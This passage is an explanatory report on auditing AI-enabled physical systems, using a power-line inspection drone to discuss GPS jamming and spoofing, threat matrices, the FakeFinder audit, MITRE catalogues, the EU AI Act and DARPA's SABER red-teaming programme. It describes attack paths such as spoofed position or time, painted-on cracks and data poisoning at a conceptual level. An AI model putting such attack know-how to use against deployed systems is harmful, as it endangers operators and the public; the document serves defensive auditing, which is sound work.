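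Before testing, the auditors need a claim that a test could disprove. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that such a claim should state what is under test, how it should behave, the pass mark and the conditions. For the drone, the claim might be that the system assigns at least 99% of cracked insulators to the right pylon while someone spoofs GPS from a kilometre away. Good results in fog would not support that claim, because a system that tolerates one kind of disturbance may not tolerate another.

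### When location or time is wrong

GPS receivers supply the time as well as a position, and many systems depend on both. Shostack + Associates therefore ask two questions: whether the location is unaffected, jammed or spoofed, and whether the time is. The answers form a matrix of nine boxes, and the team writes the worst consequence in each. For the drone, the matrix might look like this:

| | Location unaffected | Location jammed | Location spoofed |
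|---|---|---|---|
| **Time unaffected** | None | Staff have to sort the photographs by hand | Crew goes to the wrong pylon |
| **Time jammed** | Little, if the receiver's own clock keeps running | Staff have to sort the photographs by hand | Crew goes to the wrong pylon |
| **Time spoofed** | Crew goes to the wrong pylon | Staff have to sort photographs that may have the wrong date | Crew goes to the wrong pylon, and the inspection record has the wrong date |

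A false time can send the crew to the wrong pylon even when every position is correct, so protecting only the position data would not be enough. Jamming does less harm than spoofing here because the staff can see that data are missing.

Shostack + Associates advise teams to consider the worst case first and leave likelihood until they choose defences. This helps when people dismiss an attack as too unlikely to think through, as the advisory notes many have done with GPS attacks outside war zones. The drawback is a long list of alarming possibilities, so teams still have to consider likelihood before spending money.

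The advisory also suggests considering how long an attack lasts. An hour of jamming might delay one inspection, while a year of spoofing could corrupt several rounds of inspections and any training data taken from them. Front-line staff can help, because they may already have seen GPS fail between tall buildings. Shostack + Associates estimate that the analysis takes an hour or less for a system that depends little on GPS, and up to a few hours per business line for one that depends on it more.

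The matrix covers only GPS. An auditor could extend it by asking whether the camera is working, blinded or deceived, but that would increase the number of boxes from nine to 27. A fourth input would bring the total to 81, too many for most teams to examine closely.

### Choosing and rating the tests

Ashley and Brennen write in *AI Assurance* that FakeFinder, a deepfake detector that IQT Labs audited, needed at least eight cloud servers and shared storage. The auditors had to consider combinations of these parts, and eight servers alone form 28 pairs.

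The auditors first listed every software library in FakeFinder by name and version, looked up its known vulnerabilities and checked whether an attacker could exploit them in FakeFinder. Checking every cloud configuration would have taken too long, so they examined only the one in the project's instructions. A software engineer then read the code and found a severe flaw in how the system handled uploaded files. An attacker could use the flaw to view other users' files or replace parts of the running program.

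The team didn't use fuzzing, a common test in which a program sends a system many different normal and abnormal inputs to see what makes it fail. Few ready-made tools could generate suitable video frames, and the team didn't have time to build one during the three-month audit. Other systems with cameras or sensors are likely to be hard to fuzz for the same reason, since ordinary security tools mostly generate text and files.

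Search software could do some of this work. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military uses of civilian research, describes OpenSBT, a program that searches simulated driving scenarios for failures. Its developers have tried it on automatic emergency braking in two simulators. The white paper proposes using it to find jamming or spoofing that makes a drone's navigation fail, but gives no results for this use.

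Once a test attack succeeds, the auditors rate its risk. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for road vehicle cybersecurity, engineers separately rate the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy. They also rate how feasible the attack is, for example by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity it requires.

When an attacker chooses the target, feasibility is often a better guide than frequency. If stray spoofing affects 2% of the power company's 500 flights a year, the company should expect about ten such incidents annually. It can estimate such a rate from field observations, but it can't use them to estimate the chance that someone will hide the damage on the one pylon whose failure would black out a hospital.

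### What the catalogues, standards and law cover

No widely used document covers the whole path from a false physical signal to a wrong decision by a learned model. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes two catalogues that cover different parts of it. ATLAS lists methods of attacking machine learning, and EMB3D lists threats to embedded devices, the small computers inside products such as cameras and industrial controllers.

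| Document | What it covers | What it leaves to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on models and their data, such as poisoning and altered inputs | How light, sound or radio waves enter a sensor's electronics |
| MITRE EMB3D | Threats that follow from a device's features, with countermeasures | How a learned model responds to a false reading |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | A process for managing cybersecurity risk throughout a vehicle's life | Which attacks to try on a perception model, and what counts as a pass |
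| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | A legal duty to make high-risk AI systems accurate, robust and secure | The test methods and pass marks |

ATLAS includes attackers who alter the physical scene a model gets its data from, so it would help an auditor think of painted-on cracks. With EMB3D, the auditor lists a device's features, such as wireless updates, and looks up the threats that apply. The auditor could still miss the matching software in the drone example, because the fault lies in how it matches two correct pieces of data. A catalogue is therefore most useful as a check for forgotten attacks after the auditor has sketched the system.

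Article 15 is the only one of the four with direct legal force. Owotogbe and colleagues explain that providers who breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The pylon classifier might fall under the earlier date if it counts as a safety component in the electricity supply. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's rules on vehicle approval.

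### Few audits examine physical systems

Aircraft makers already have to test how components work together. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as evidence of what can happen when such checks fail. They searched 4,259 records for AI audits that examine more than the model and found 58 suitable documents.

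Of these documents, 82.8% target purely algorithmic systems. Only 6.9% (four documents) cover robots, and 10.3% cover devices without moving parts. Most (65.5%) propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Some are presented as assessments of a system but measure only its model. For example, one study of software that classifies skin cancers reports measures such as sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model detects.

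The 6.9% describes only the documents that Davis and colleagues found, so the share of all AI security tests that involve robots may differ. They searched for the word "audit" and its variants, so they could have missed work that researchers describe as red teaming or penetration testing. They also searched mainly academic databases, which contain few internal company audits. The search ended in November 2024, so the review doesn't cover audits published since then. The number of documents had been rising every year, and 29.3% of them date from 2024.

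Owotogbe and colleagues provide a more recent list of what an audit of AI robustness should include. They derived 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were in agreement, and 41 of the requirements met the study's threshold for strong support. The team added a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers, after comments from two participants.

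The survey is better evidence that the requirements sound reasonable than that they work. It is easy to agree that an audit should be independent and well documented. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited responded, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the requirements in a real audit.

One requirement is to trace selected failures across the layers of a system, as an auditor must do when investigating a cross-layer attack. The requirement lists data, models, software, services, infrastructure and human interaction, but not sensor hardware. An auditor who followed the list literally could start with a false position in the GPS log and never ask how it got there. The requirement on outside components partly fills this gap, since most companies buy their sensors.

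### SABER: testing military systems in the field

Through its SABER programme, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying to build a team that can attack AI-enabled military vehicles under realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations of attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model, so the results may not show what an enemy could do.

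DARPA's SABER programme covers the physical layers as well as the model. According to Executive Gov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* (2025), the team will combine physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare techniques. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes large language models but counts tampering with the software that runs a model as a valid attack. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's programme manager said that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

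The plan has four stages over 24 months. The team prepares for four months, then spends nine months attacking uncrewed ground vehicles in four exercises, with time between them to improve its methods. It then repeats the process with drones and finally writes up the methods that worked. A single exercise would mostly show how well the first set of attacks worked, but later exercises can show whether attackers do better as they learn.

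No results from these exercises appear to be public as of October 2026. The latest news concerns contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award in February. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests, so some of the work could continue until 2028. DARPA's programme page, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, still describes the risks to AI systems on the battlefield as largely unknown.

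A similar field exercise preceded SABER. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) describes a trial in South Australia in late 2023, in which Australian scientists simulated attacks on robotic ground vehicles through electronic warfare, optical sensors and satellite positioning. Cooper gives no success rates, and the military may also keep SABER's most useful findings secret, since an enemy could learn from them which attacks work.

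### Testing many paths or a few thoroughly

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI red teams look for flaws in individual models and overlook how models interact with users and their surroundings. They recommend that a team with both technical and social expertise test the whole system, as well as the model, throughout the system's development. The drone example supports their argument, since testing the classifier alone would never reveal the clock error.

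A broad audit can't examine each path closely. Suppose the budget allows 300 independent attack attempts. If the auditors make all 300 on one path and every attempt fails, they can be 95% confident that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. If they spread the attempts evenly over 15 paths and all 20 on a path fail, they can conclude only that the success rate on that path is probably below 14%.

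One successful attack proves that a path exists. Auditors can therefore begin with a few attempts on many paths, then spend the rest of the budget on those where an attack worked or where success would do the most harm. If only a few attempts were made on a path and all failed, the report should list it as lightly tested, not as safe.

### Testing radio attacks within the law

Auditors can't freely test GPS spoofing outdoors. US law bans the use of GPS jammers, and most countries restrict unlicensed transmission on these frequencies because a test signal could mislead nearby aircraft or ships. The US Air Force flight tests described earlier took place in restricted airspace with the cooperation of air traffic control, which few civilian auditors can arrange.

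Testing through cables or in shielded enclosures avoids the legal problem, but it can't show whether a transmitter on the ground would reach the drone in flight. For the pylon drone, the auditors could record the receiver's output during a cable test and feed it to the matching software along with real photographs. That would show whether a false signal already in the receiver makes the software choose the wrong pylon. The auditors should state in their report that nobody tested whether the signal could reach the receiver over the air.

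### Access and independence

An outside auditor has less reason to play down bad results but often sees less of the system. Owotogbe and colleagues describe black-box, white-box and "outside-the-box" access, the last of which adds material such as documentation, code, training data and the developer's test results. Outside-the-box access may matter most for a system with sensors, because an auditor could not tell from the outputs alone where the camera gets its time.

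Davis and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the audits they reviewed took an internal approach, which they attribute partly to limited access. Over half of the audits did not explicitly assign anyone the role of auditor. Davis and colleagues describe a compromise in which a "collaborative auditor" comes from outside but works with the organisation to obtain information. The organisation may still influence what the auditor sees, so it helps if the auditor chooses the attack paths and can publish the results without permission.

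Commercial secrecy is a weak reason for refusing access altogether. Davis and colleagues point out that regulators get full access to medical devices under a shared international audit programme, even though the manufacturers also have secrets to protect.

Sometimes the organisation under audit lacks access too. The power company may have bought its GPS receiver from a supplier that won't explain how the receiver detects spoofing. Owotogbe and colleagues' 44th requirement is that auditors identify such components and state how limited access restricts their conclusions. If the auditors tested the receiver only from the outside, their result applies to the software version they tested and could change with the supplier's next update. Shostack + Associates recommend reviewing a threat analysis at least once a year, and sooner if the technology or the threats change substantially.
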